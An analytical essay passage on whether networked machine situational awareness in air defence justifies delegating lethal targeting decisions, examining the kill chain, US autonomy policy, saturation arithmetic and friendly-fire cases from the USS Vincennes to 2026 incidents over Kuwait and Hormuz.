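# Machine situational awareness and the delegation of lethal judgment

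## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine situational awareness is the ability of linked sensors and computers to keep track of what is in an area, identify it and determine where it is heading. Armed forces network radars, aircraft and ships so that each unit can use what the others detect, which produces a wider and more current picture than any one crew could assemble. Some people conclude that where a machine has the better picture, it should make more of the decisions to kill. Air defence is the natural case for examining this argument, because attackers arrive within minutes or seconds and software already performs many of the tasks involved.

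In the early hours of 23 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a US Army crew in Kuwait was operating a Patriot battery, a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the crew had up to 50 tracks to watch. A track is the system's record of one detected object, with its position, speed, number and identity label. One track carried the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and was heading straight for the battery. A coded radio challenge got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. They fired, and the missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was coming in to land, killing the pilot and the navigator.

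Both sides of the dispute can use this case. A machine mislabeled a friendly aircraft and people acted on the label, which counts against trusting the machine. But relying on the human check also looks risky, because those people had a minute to catch the mistake and did not. The battery had no direct connection to the wider network that night, so supporters of networked systems can argue that the crew had too little machine awareness rather than too much.

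### Six steps from detection to assessment

An engagement has six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess. Machines do nearly all of the detection. The radar sends pulses, and software separates the echoes of aircraft from those of birds, rain and hills. A person chooses the settings and the sector to search. To track an object, the computer joins successive echoes into one record, called a track. If several sensors report the same object, the computer merges their reports, which is called sensor fusion. Operators watch for tracks that double, jump or vanish, and decide which tracks deserve attention.

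To identify a track, the software compares its height, speed and path with stored criteria, considers any reply to the radio challenge and attaches a label. The operator can accept or override the label, and can use information the computer never receives, such as a flight schedule or a voice on the radio. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* outlines an anti-drone procedure in which final approval to engage follows a last check of classification and identification, and is subject to the law and to the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. In this decision, the machine ranks the threats and proposes a weapon, and the person approves, refuses or, in an automatic mode, does not stop the machine.

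After firing, the machine takes over again. It computes the point of interception and guides the missile, and an operator can at most abort. During assessment, the sensors show whether the object has fallen or is still flying, and a person or a preset rule determines whether to shoot again. This step checks only whether the object was destroyed, not whether it was hostile, so the track of a Tornado jet that has been hit ends on the screen just as a hostile missile's does.

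People also make decisions long before any track appears. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for the manuals of ships' combat systems, describes how crews enter "doctrine" by hand, rules that select and adjust the system's automatic reactions to threats. A ship that fires with nobody pressing a button is therefore still carrying out a human choice, but one made hours or weeks earlier about a kind of target rather than the object now on the screen.

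### What awareness consists of

Researchers on human performance commonly follow Mica Endsley, who divided situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. Endsley developed the scheme for pilots and other human operators, but it also applies to a network, which can be right at one level and wrong at the next. In Kuwait the radar correctly detected an object at about 18,000 feet that was starting to descend. The object was wrongly labeled a missile when it was a friendly aircraft going home. The projection that it would strike the battery was therefore also wrong, because the aircraft would have landed.

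A claim that machine awareness has improved needs to specify the level of awareness, such as perception or understanding. More radars with longer range improve perception almost automatically. They improve understanding only if their measurements help distinguish the objects that matter, and a descending aircraft and a diving missile can have similar heights, speeds and headings.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) exists to make up for this. A ground station or an aircraft sends a coded signal, and equipment aboard the other aircraft replies. The Ministry of Defence lists five modes, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. A valid reply identifies a friend, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the equipment may have failed, the two sides may not hold the same codes, or the aircraft may be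 a civilian one that carries no military code. The inquiry into the Kuwait incident concluded both that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a loss of power, and that the missile battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

Data links carry tracks and identities between units. US and allied ships, aircraft and batteries share them over Link 16, and the set of all tracks that a network shows its users is the air picture. The Patriot crew had only limited access to it because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, a shared picture would have shown that the Tornado was one of a pair, that the other aircraft's IFF was working, and that the flight was keeping to the published airspace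 procedures. The Cove and the inquiry both judged that a crew with this information would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly, which is plausible but hypothetical.

### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who selects the target.

- In a **semi-autonomous** weapon system, a person selects the targets, either singly or as a specific group such as one particular formation of tanks. The system may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying candidates and timing the shot.
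- An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets itself, while a person has the means to stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
- An **autonomous** weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention by an operator. The directive treats operator-supervised systems as a subset of these.

Academic writers more often describe a human as "in the loop", which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, or "on the loop", which is closest to operator supervision. Delegation means letting a system select and engage targets without a person approving each engagement, so it covers both supervised and unsupervised systems.

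The word "autonomous" can cause confusion because it can also describe a unit working apart from its headquarters. The Ministry of Defence uses it in this sense when it describes the Patriot battery as operating autonomously. Under the directive's test, the engagement was semi-autonomous because the crew chose to launch at that track. This classification depends on a person having made the selection, regardless of how much information that person had besides a symbol supplied by the machine.

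A weapon's engineering does not determine its category either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. Delegation concerns whether the machine is permitted to use an ability, which is separate from whether it has that ability. A force could therefore improve its sensors for decades without loosening the requirement for an operator's decision.

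### What an object is, and whether to attack it

Two questions must be answered before a weapon is launched at a tracked object: what the object is, and whether it may and should be attacked now. "Lethal judgment" means answering the second. A correct answer to the first does not always settle the second. If the network correctly identifies an enemy bomber, an officer who is certain the aircraft is hostile must still consider whether its crew is trying to surrender, whether a ceasefire has just begun, and whether the wreck would fall on a town.

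In practice, a rule often merges the two questions. The Patriot crew's rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. Once the target was labelled as one and no IFF reply contradicted the label, the rule largely settled whether to fire, and the Ministry of Defence found that the crew had complied with it. The directive also combines the questions when it defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or group of targets "for engagement", since the last two words include the judgment.

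### The argument in five premises

The case for letting machines take more decisions to kill, on the ground that they have the better picture, comes down to five premises.

1. A fused network knows more about the situation than its crew does.
2. What it knows includes what each object is.
3. Its errors are rare, and more sources remove them.
4. A person between the picture and the weapon adds delay and catches few errors.
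5. Once the facts are in, they settle the decision to kill.

Therefore delegation should grow as awareness improves.

"Knows" here means "holds information in a form that software can act on". In this sense, the opening premise is the easiest to grant, at least for position and movement, because no crew can keep the speed and height of 50 objects in mind and update them every few seconds. But a crew may have heard at a briefing that friendly aircraft would return by a certain route, which the computer has on record only if somebody entered it.

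The premise about identity is a stronger claim because it goes beyond measurement to inference. A radar measures distance and direction, but somebody has to infer hostility from behaviour, from a reply or its absence, and from assumptions about who is likely to be flying there. The premise about errors combines two claims, that errors are rare and that additional sources remove them, and either could be false on its own. Whether errors are rare depends on the denominator, since an error rate that is small per track may be large per missile fired. Additional sources remove errors only if they do not all make the same ones.

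The premise about the person compares the system with an operator to the system without one, so it can hold even if the system often errs. If operators approve nearly everything the system proposes, removing them saves time and barely reduces accuracy. An opponent has to show that people do catch errors, that they could under better conditions, or that they are worth keeping for some other reason.

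The argument relies mostly on its last premise. Without it, the other four establish only that machines should do the identifying, and a person could still decide whether to use force. The last premise looks close to true in some cases. For example, a ballistic missile falling on a city has nobody aboard and no innocent reason to be there. The argument's scope depends largely on how many uses of force resemble that one.

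### From network-centric warfare to information advantage

Much of the history behind this argument involves network-centric warfare, a theory of the late 1990s. Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) presented it in *Network Centric Warfare*, an article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. GCN (1998), a trade paper on government computing, credited Arthur Cebrowski, a vice admiral, with coining the term. He told the paper that the most valued feature of such warfare was access to information at all levels, and that operations this complex work best when forces organise from the bottom up. Hammes, a Marine colonel, responded in the same journal with *War Isn’t A Rational Business*, which took the article to promise total dominance to whoever owned the networks and disputed its reliance on business studies.

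In 1999 the book *Network Centric Warfare*, by Alberts, Garstka and Stein, gave a fuller statement of the idea, defining it as linking sensors, decision makers and shooters to produce shared awareness, faster command and more combat power. According to a summary by AFCEA, a military communications association, a 2001 Defense Department report to Congress arranged the claims in a chain: networking improves the sharing of information, sharing improves situational awareness, awareness speeds up command, and all of this makes missions more effective. Every link concerns people knowing more and acting sooner, and none includes a proposal that a machine should choose the target.

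Alberts and colleagues rejected that reading. They wrote that the theory did not mean letting a network run the fighting. Nor, in their view, did it call for heavier use of automation, though they saw a place for automated tools. They thought a near-real-time view of things that move or emit signals would reduce uncertainty, but that predicting human behaviour would stay far out of reach. They expected the identity and location of adversaries to be among the hardest things to establish. On Endsley's scale, they were confident about perception and much less confident about the other two levels.

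Even so, the book contains the plainest form of the inference from awareness to looser control. The US Navy brought the F-14 fighter into service in 1972, with a radar that showed the crew a target symbol where the older F-4's radar had shown raw echoes. For six years the Navy went on directing F-14s to their targets from ships and control aircraft, as it had with the F-4. In a 1978 exercise, Australian F-111 aircraft broke through a battle group's defences. F-14 crews were tracking the intruders, but a controller aboard a ship sent the crews towards targets that did not exist. The following year the fleet adopted "Command by Negation", under which crews could engage at will unless a commander told them otherwise.

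The rule has the same structure as operator supervision, in which action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. But the Navy handed the decision to other people, who had the better view and could still judge what they saw. The evidence comes from a single exercise, recounted by advocates, in which the visible failure was that raiders got through. It gives little indication of how often crews with more freedom to shoot would have fired on the wrong aircraft.

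A theory about informed people became an argument for machines mostly because of speed. Alberts and colleagues had already observed that, in many activities, information now moved so fast that the remaining limit was how quickly people could decide, which was set "by the firings of neurons, by the speed of thought". They did not conclude that people should stop making the decisions, and they warned that speed of command could be irrelevant or harmful in some circumstances. But anyone who regards the human decision as the bottleneck has a reason to remove the human once software can make it.

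Cebrowski later directed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. In the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, he cited Afghanistan and Iraq as encouraging evidence of progress and urged the department to continue so that it would keep its competitive advantage. The fashionable terms are now "information advantage" and "decision advantage". The hope is still largely to understand and decide sooner than the enemy, though the software has changed. Just Security describes how the company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps and offer commanders courses of action. Much of this work takes place before anyone aims a weapon, so rules that classify individual weapons may not cover it.

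In June 2026, President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09 (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, critics told a Washington hearing that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They see the seconds a person adds as time for checking, which faster machines reduce. The Pentagon has meanwhile begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for setting it up, issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

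## The case for delegation: speed, saturation and human error

Supporters of delegation make two arguments against having a person decide whether to fire an air-defense weapon. People are slow, so a missile may arrive while an operator is still identifying it. They also make mistakes under stress, and have fired on airliners that their own radars were tracking correctly. Both arguments support the premise that a person adds delay and catches few errors. But reducing delay requires a machine that fires sooner, while preventing mistaken attacks requires one that needs stronger evidence before it fires.

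### What the supporters argue

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, based the moral case for delegation on how soldiers behave. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. An armed robot would feel no anger or fear, and it would not need to shoot to protect itself when it was unsure of its target. A soldier who waits to see whether a car will stop at a checkpoint may be killed, but a robot could wait with only equipment at risk.

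Arkin also expected machines to combine information from more sources, and faster, than a person can before using lethal force. He thought they could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency under stress to distort new information to fit existing beliefs. His example was the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin proposed a component called an ethical governor, which checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out. The governor allows the action only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule requires it. Under Arkin's standard, the robot must be better than the soldiers it replaces, but need not be perfect. He did not think that existing machines met this standard, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium on such weapons while research continued, though not a ban.

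Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, made the legal case in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that their legality depends on where and how a commander uses them. On their account, people still make the important choices, but they make them earlier, when they decide what the weapon may attack, where, and with how much risk to bystanders. They also expected some future combat to move too fast for human operators to keep up.

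Officials mostly justify delegation by the need for speed. Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, told *The New York Times* in November 2023 that whether people made individual decisions would be the difference between winning and losing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied similar reasoning to military AI as a whole in a January 2026 strategy memorandum, writing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not behave quite as intended. His judgment concerns the pace of adoption and includes no estimate of how often a faster system would hit the wrong target.

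Arkin's argument is hard to combine with the argument from speed. Arkin's robot can wait because nobody dies if it is destroyed. A warship's defences protect a crew of about 300, so waiting endangers them whether a sailor or a computer makes the decision. Arkin's argument is much stronger for a launcher with nobody near it, which could let a doubtful contact come closer. But a commander who buys machines for their speed will probably not make them wait.

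### A time budget for one missile and for several

A sea-skimming missile flies just above the waves, so that the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for as long as possible. Because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, a radar can see somewhat beyond the visible horizon. A standard approximation for the range at which it can first detect an object is

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

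where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives some 90 seconds after it comes over the horizon.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose, for illustration, that the system needs 10 seconds to confirm the track, and that the ship's interceptors average 900 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 2 kilometres away. After each attempt, it takes another 5 seconds to see whether it worked. The last useful launch then comes about 83 seconds after detection.

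Without an operator, the ship has time for five successive attempts. An operator who needs 15 seconds to approve the engagement reduces that to four, and one who needs a minute reduces it to two. If each attempt independently has a 70 percent chance of success, the missile gets through about 0.2 percent of the time with no operator, 0.8 percent with the faster operator and 9 percent with the slower one. Requiring human approval against a single missile of this kind therefore adds little risk if the operator decides promptly, but considerably more if the operator hesitates.

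The result changes if several missiles cross the horizon together. If one operator approves the engagements one at a time, that operator has to make every approval within the 73 seconds between confirmation and the last useful launch.

| Seconds to approve each missile | Missiles the ship can engage in time |
|---|---|
| 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 |

If each approval takes 15 seconds, the operator approves the interception of the fifth missile two seconds too late. An attacker can saturate the defence in this way by firing one more missile than it can handle, without needing a better missile. Speed has a similar effect. A missile flying at 900 metres per second leaves about 16 seconds between a confirmed track and the last useful interceptor launch, which is only enough time for one quick approval.

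The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that approving each missile separately fails. A person can instead approve a whole salvo at once, which would still be semi-autonomous under US policy. One 15-second decision covering five missiles would let the ship begin firing at all of them 25 seconds after detection. But the machine would already have determined what belongs to the group, and if a friendly helicopter were flying among the missiles, the operator would have 15 seconds to notice it.

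The ship's hardware also limits its defense. Many of the US Navy's older interceptors need a radar beam on the target in the last seconds of flight, and an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has three radars that can provide one. If eight missiles arrive close together, a computer that approves all eight engagements instantly still has to ration those beams.

A better picture also gives people more time, which matters more for the argument from awareness. An airborne radar at 7,600 metres has a horizon of about 370 kilometres for the same missile, or 20 minutes of flight instead of 90 seconds. The radar may not detect so small an object at that distance, and aircraft are not always overhead. But where a network provides this warning, it weakens the case for removing the operator on grounds of speed. Improved awareness and the need for speed are separate reasons for delegation, and they tend not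 to be strong in the same situations.

The need for speed is clearest at very short range. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence, is effective out to roughly 1.5 kilometres, and a missile at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in five seconds. That is too little time for anyone to usefully approve each burst, so a crew that wants the gun to protect the ship has to switch it to automatic beforehand and be ready to stop it.

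### The Red Sea since 2023

In October 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen began launching missiles and drones at Israel, and soon afterwards at ships in the Red Sea. The attacks gave navies their longest test in decades of the conditions that supporters of delegation describe. On the first day, according to CNN, the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over about ten hours. On 9 January 2024, by the US military's count, American and British forces shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and one ballistic missile in a single attack.

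Associated Press journalists who visited the destroyer USS Laboon that June reported that crews sometimes had only seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and fire. Commander Eric Blomberg, the ship's captain, told them that the Houthis needed to get only one weapon through. The closest known call came on 30 January 2024, when, according to CNN, a cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers a mile in a little over five seconds.

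The Navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 220 missiles and 160 five-inch gun rounds in the campaign so far. It has said much less about how often crews used automatic modes. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, described the available modes in *Army of None* (2018). Aegis, the system that connects the radar, computers and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers, has a setting called Auto-Special that fires without further approval at any tracked object that fits the crew's preset rules, or doctrine. The crew can block every launch with a single switch.

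These figures suggest that fast decisions are needed in bursts. About 380 shots over 15 months is fewer than one a day across all the ships involved, and many were at drones that fly at the speed of a car and give a crew several minutes to respond. A captain could switch to an automatic mode for the few minutes of a heavy attack. Knowing when to switch is difficult because an attack that begins with a missile that has already come over the horizon leaves little time to change settings.

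No Houthi weapon hit a US warship in those 15 months, so crews mostly kept up with the attacks while keeping people involved in decisions to fire. But crews also fired on friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes an investigation which found that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the error. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles, both of which failed, at an American Reaper drone after asking its partners whether the aircraft was theirs and getting no confirmation. The Hessen's crew had time to ask, and faster software would not have told them whose drone it was.

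### USS Stark and the cost of not firing

Failing to fire can also kill people, though critics of delegation tend to discuss shots that nobody should have fired. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit the ship, which had fired nothing, and 37 sailors died.

The crew had known about the jet for roughly an hour. An American radar aircraft had reported it, the ship's own radar was tracking it, and the crew radioed it twice. The ship's radars did not pick up the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one only seconds before it hit. The Phalanx was in standby mode. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed the captain and the officer in charge of the operations room for failing to recognise the danger and prepare the ship's defences. Their orders would have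 allowed them to defend the ship.

On Endsley's scale, the crew perceived the aircraft and correctly understood that it was Iraqi, but were wrong about what it would do next. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. Iraq said afterwards that its pilot had also made an error, mistaking the Stark for one of those ships.

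The Stark case supports automatic defence against missiles better than any other case here. With the gun in automatic mode, nobody would have had to judge Iraqi intentions before it fired, because an object closing on a frigate at that height and speed has no peaceful explanation and carries no people. The gun might still have failed, because the Stark's Phalanx was mounted towards the stern and the superstructure blocked part of its forward view, so the ship also needed to turn.

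Letting a machine attack the jet is a different proposal. Before the jet fired, the Stark's computers were tracking an aircraft from a country at peace with the United States, and it was behaving as many others had. A rule to destroy every such aircraft would have saved the Stark, but it would also have killed pilots who flew the same way and never attacked.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Fourteen months later, the crew of a better-equipped ship, partly with the Stark in mind, made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The plane, Iran Air Flight 655, was flying to Dubai on a commercial air route, 27 minutes behind schedule. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290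 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, had the data that Aegis had recorded. The tapes showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily from take-off and was flying at about 12,000 feet and about 380 knots when the ship fired. But in the last minutes, crew members reported that it was descending and accelerating towards the ship. Fogarty suggested in his report that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had led them to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. This is the scenario fulfillment that Arkin later took up.

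The USS Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 is the best evidence that people can introduce errors into accurate machine information. The ship's radar correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat, and he was in the middle of a gun battle. Software reading the altitude directly would not have mistaken the climb for a dive.

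But Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. It held the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and any IFF replies. The airliner was sending a civilian code. One operator also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought this code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment pointing there. A computer would have had to reconcile the same two codes, and the result would have depended on which one its designers had programmed it to prioritize.

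A machine's behaviour would also have depended on its firing rule. If the rule required a descent towards the ship, the machine would not have fired on the airliner. If it required only an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield that kept closing and did not respond to warnings, the machine would have fired, perhaps earlier than the crew did. Rogers had announced that he intended to engage at 20 nautical miles, then held off until the aircraft was at about half that distance. Although the extra minute did not save the passengers, Rogers used it to look for more evidence, which a machine set to fire automatically at 20 miles would not have done.

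The frigate USS Sides, about 20 miles away, was tracking the same contact, and its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged that it was no threat. He drew on more than the radar data, considering the contact's path and lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and what Iranian aircraft had done in the past. Aboard the Vincennes, somebody called out that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the call, but the suggestion did not prevail.

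The layout of the equipment contributed to the mistake. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it on a smaller display and work out from the changing number whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Later analysts have also pointed to the track numbers. Two ships had assigned the aircraft different numbers, the network kept one of them, and the discarded number passed to another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked for the old number would have got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft, and the supposed human error would have begun with how the data link handled track numbers.

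After the investigation, the Navy was urged to improve the displays. An arrow showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending would have addressed the crew's error and left the decision with the captain. Delegation would also have removed the misreading, but it would have given the firing decision to a system that had no way of knowing passengers were aboard.

### Flight PS752 and the misaligned battery

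The machine's measurements were good in the Vincennes case but wrong in Tehran on 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, a Boeing 737, took off for Kyiv shortly after six in the morning. A Tor battery, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle, fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 176 people aboard.

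According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation investigators, published in March 2021, the crew had moved the battery without realigning its direction-finding with north, which left an error of more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to the command centre, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired, although the procedures did not permit an operator to fire without reaching the centre.

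Iran's account comes from the state whose forces shot down the airliner. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up a forensic team that reported in June 2021. The team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated and thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It placed much of the blame on the authorities who had put the battery on alert beside a working airport and left the airspace open. It also criticised Iran for offering little evidence for its explanation.

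A supporter of delegation can fairly say that the human check made things worse, because a person broke the one rule that would have prevented the attack. A machine that obeyed the rule would have held its fire when the link failed. However, the remedy in that case is an interlock, which blocks the launch until authorisation arrives. An interlock is a form of automation, but it can only prevent a launch. Arkin's ethical governor does the same when it refuses an action, and a force can install that half of the design without letting the weapon choose its targets.

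A battery with authority to select and engage targets would have received the same false heading. Its software would have processed the wrong data correctly and concluded that an object was approaching the capital on a morning when an attack was likely. A self-test or a comparison with another radar or the airport's flight plans might have revealed the misalignment. These checks improve the information whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The error in direction did not affect the height and climb readings, which gave any person or program that considered them some reason to doubt that the object was a cruise missile.

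### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The most recent cases come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the morning of 2 March, local time, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American operations in the Middle East. Its *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said that an investigation had begun but did not name the weapon.

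Official sources have added little since then. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, relying on CENTCOM's March statement, but did not explain why the friendly fire occurred.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in March, citing three people familiar with the initial accounts, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles and brought down all three F-15Es while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The War Zone repeated the report in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) but could not confirm it. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, wrote that people familiar with the incident had given *Air & Space Forces Magazine* much the same account and that CENTCOM declined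 to comment.

In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots offered an explanation for the confusion. They said they had flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait below 50 feet and in radio silence, bombed an American camp there, and so alarmed the defenders that a Kuwaiti jet fired on the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported their story and noted that it, like the account of a lone F/A-18, remained uncorroborated. The men had an interest in taking credit for the loss of three American aircraft.

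Commentators have nevertheless drawn lessons from the incident. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, described Kuwaiti operators who watched a cluttered radar picture and mistook the three jets for incoming Iranian threats. That description fits a ground battery better than a fighter pilot, and no official finding supports it. New Lines drew the opposite lesson in the title of its article, *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, although neither government has said AI played a part. A retired service member who had served in Kuwait told the magazine the shootdown was puzzling, partly because the United States sends people to train and support the allies who buy its most sophisticated weapons.

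If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, the case does not fully support either side's argument. A person in a cockpit chose the targets, so a machine's decision cannot be blamed. But the forces also had what the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) called "regionally integrated air defense networks" to protect them. Either the Kuwaiti pilot did not learn from the network that the three jets were American, which calls for a better connection, or the pilot did learn this and fired anyway, which calls for a better check. Only the investigation can show which occurred, and an automatic system would have needed the same connection to do any better.

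On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and a drone boat rescued the pilot. Conflicting explanations followed over the next two days. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency said Iranian air defences had shot it down, while Iran's military suggested another American F-16 had done it. President Trump said something might have hit the aircraft or it might have had a fault. The first American assessments also pointed to Iran, according to US media reports cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz*. But one official said intelligence agencies had detected no flashes on the ground of the kind a launch would produce, and intercepted messages reportedly showed Iranian officials asking one another who was responsible.

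CENTCOM said in its preliminary assessment on 6 December that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after the Revolutionary Guard had launched several drones and missiles at commercial shipping and American forces. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, noted that it was still unclear whether anything had directly hit the F-16. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, cited an unnamed US official who said American forces had fired on it. The leading theory in a *New York Times* story, summarised by DeCamp (2026) in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*, was that the other aircraft was also an F-16. The full investigation is still open.

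On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" as the department's term for attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces. The public record does not yet establish that somebody or something chose the wrong target, as the new phrase suggests. A pilot might have mistaken the F-16 for a drone, or fired at a real drone with a missile that then homed on the F-16. Better identification would help with the first error but do little about the second, and a machine could make either.

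The first hours after the loss also show how hard identification can be even without time pressure. American agencies had recordings, intercepts and a surviving pilot, and they still first identified the wrong country. Somebody deciding whether to fire has a small part of that evidence and perhaps a minute to consider it. This difficulty makes machine help desirable, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that the machine will identify the target correctly.

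### Shots that crews withheld

All of these incidents became known because they ended badly, so they are biased evidence about people. A crew that fires at an airliner is investigated, but when an operator decides that a threatening label is wrong and does nothing, the airliner lands and usually nobody investigates. Carlson's judgment aboard the Sides is on record only because another ship fired at the same aircraft. The sample is also biased against machines, since an automatic gun that correctly holds its fire attracts no more notice than an operator who does.

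A supporter of delegation who argues that people catch few errors would need to count the errors that people did catch. Aegis recordings like those from the Vincennes make a fair comparison between crews and software possible in principle. A navy could replay thousands of past encounters, including uneventful ones, to both under the same time limits, and compare how often each fired at friends and civilians, how often each let an attacker through, and how many seconds each took. The software should get only what the network held at the time, while the crews should also get what people on board knew from elsewhere, such as the Vincennes's airline timetable and Carlson's memory of Iranian pilots' habits.

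## What a fused air picture knows and what it leaves out

*Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) describes the air picture that a network's computers build as the position and velocity of every "piece of metal" in the sky. William Bath, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), led the group that developed the algorithms for one of the US Navy's main radar networks. In his description, the picture does not include identity, which operators and computers work out afterwards, using the picture as evidence. The opening premise, that a fused network has more information than its crew, therefore has to be tested separately for position and velocity and for identity.

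### From an echo to a track

A radar records a detection when the returning signal rises above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches fainter objects but also more echoes from waves and birds. Bath calls detections anonymous, because each gives a position and little else, and one aircraft's echo looks much like another's. The computer starts a track once several detections fit a plausible path.

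To continue the track, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look. It marks out a region around that point large enough to contain the object 99 percent of the time. The new detection has a margin of error too, and if the two regions overlap, the detection may belong to the track. If the computer decides that it does, it corrects its estimate:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

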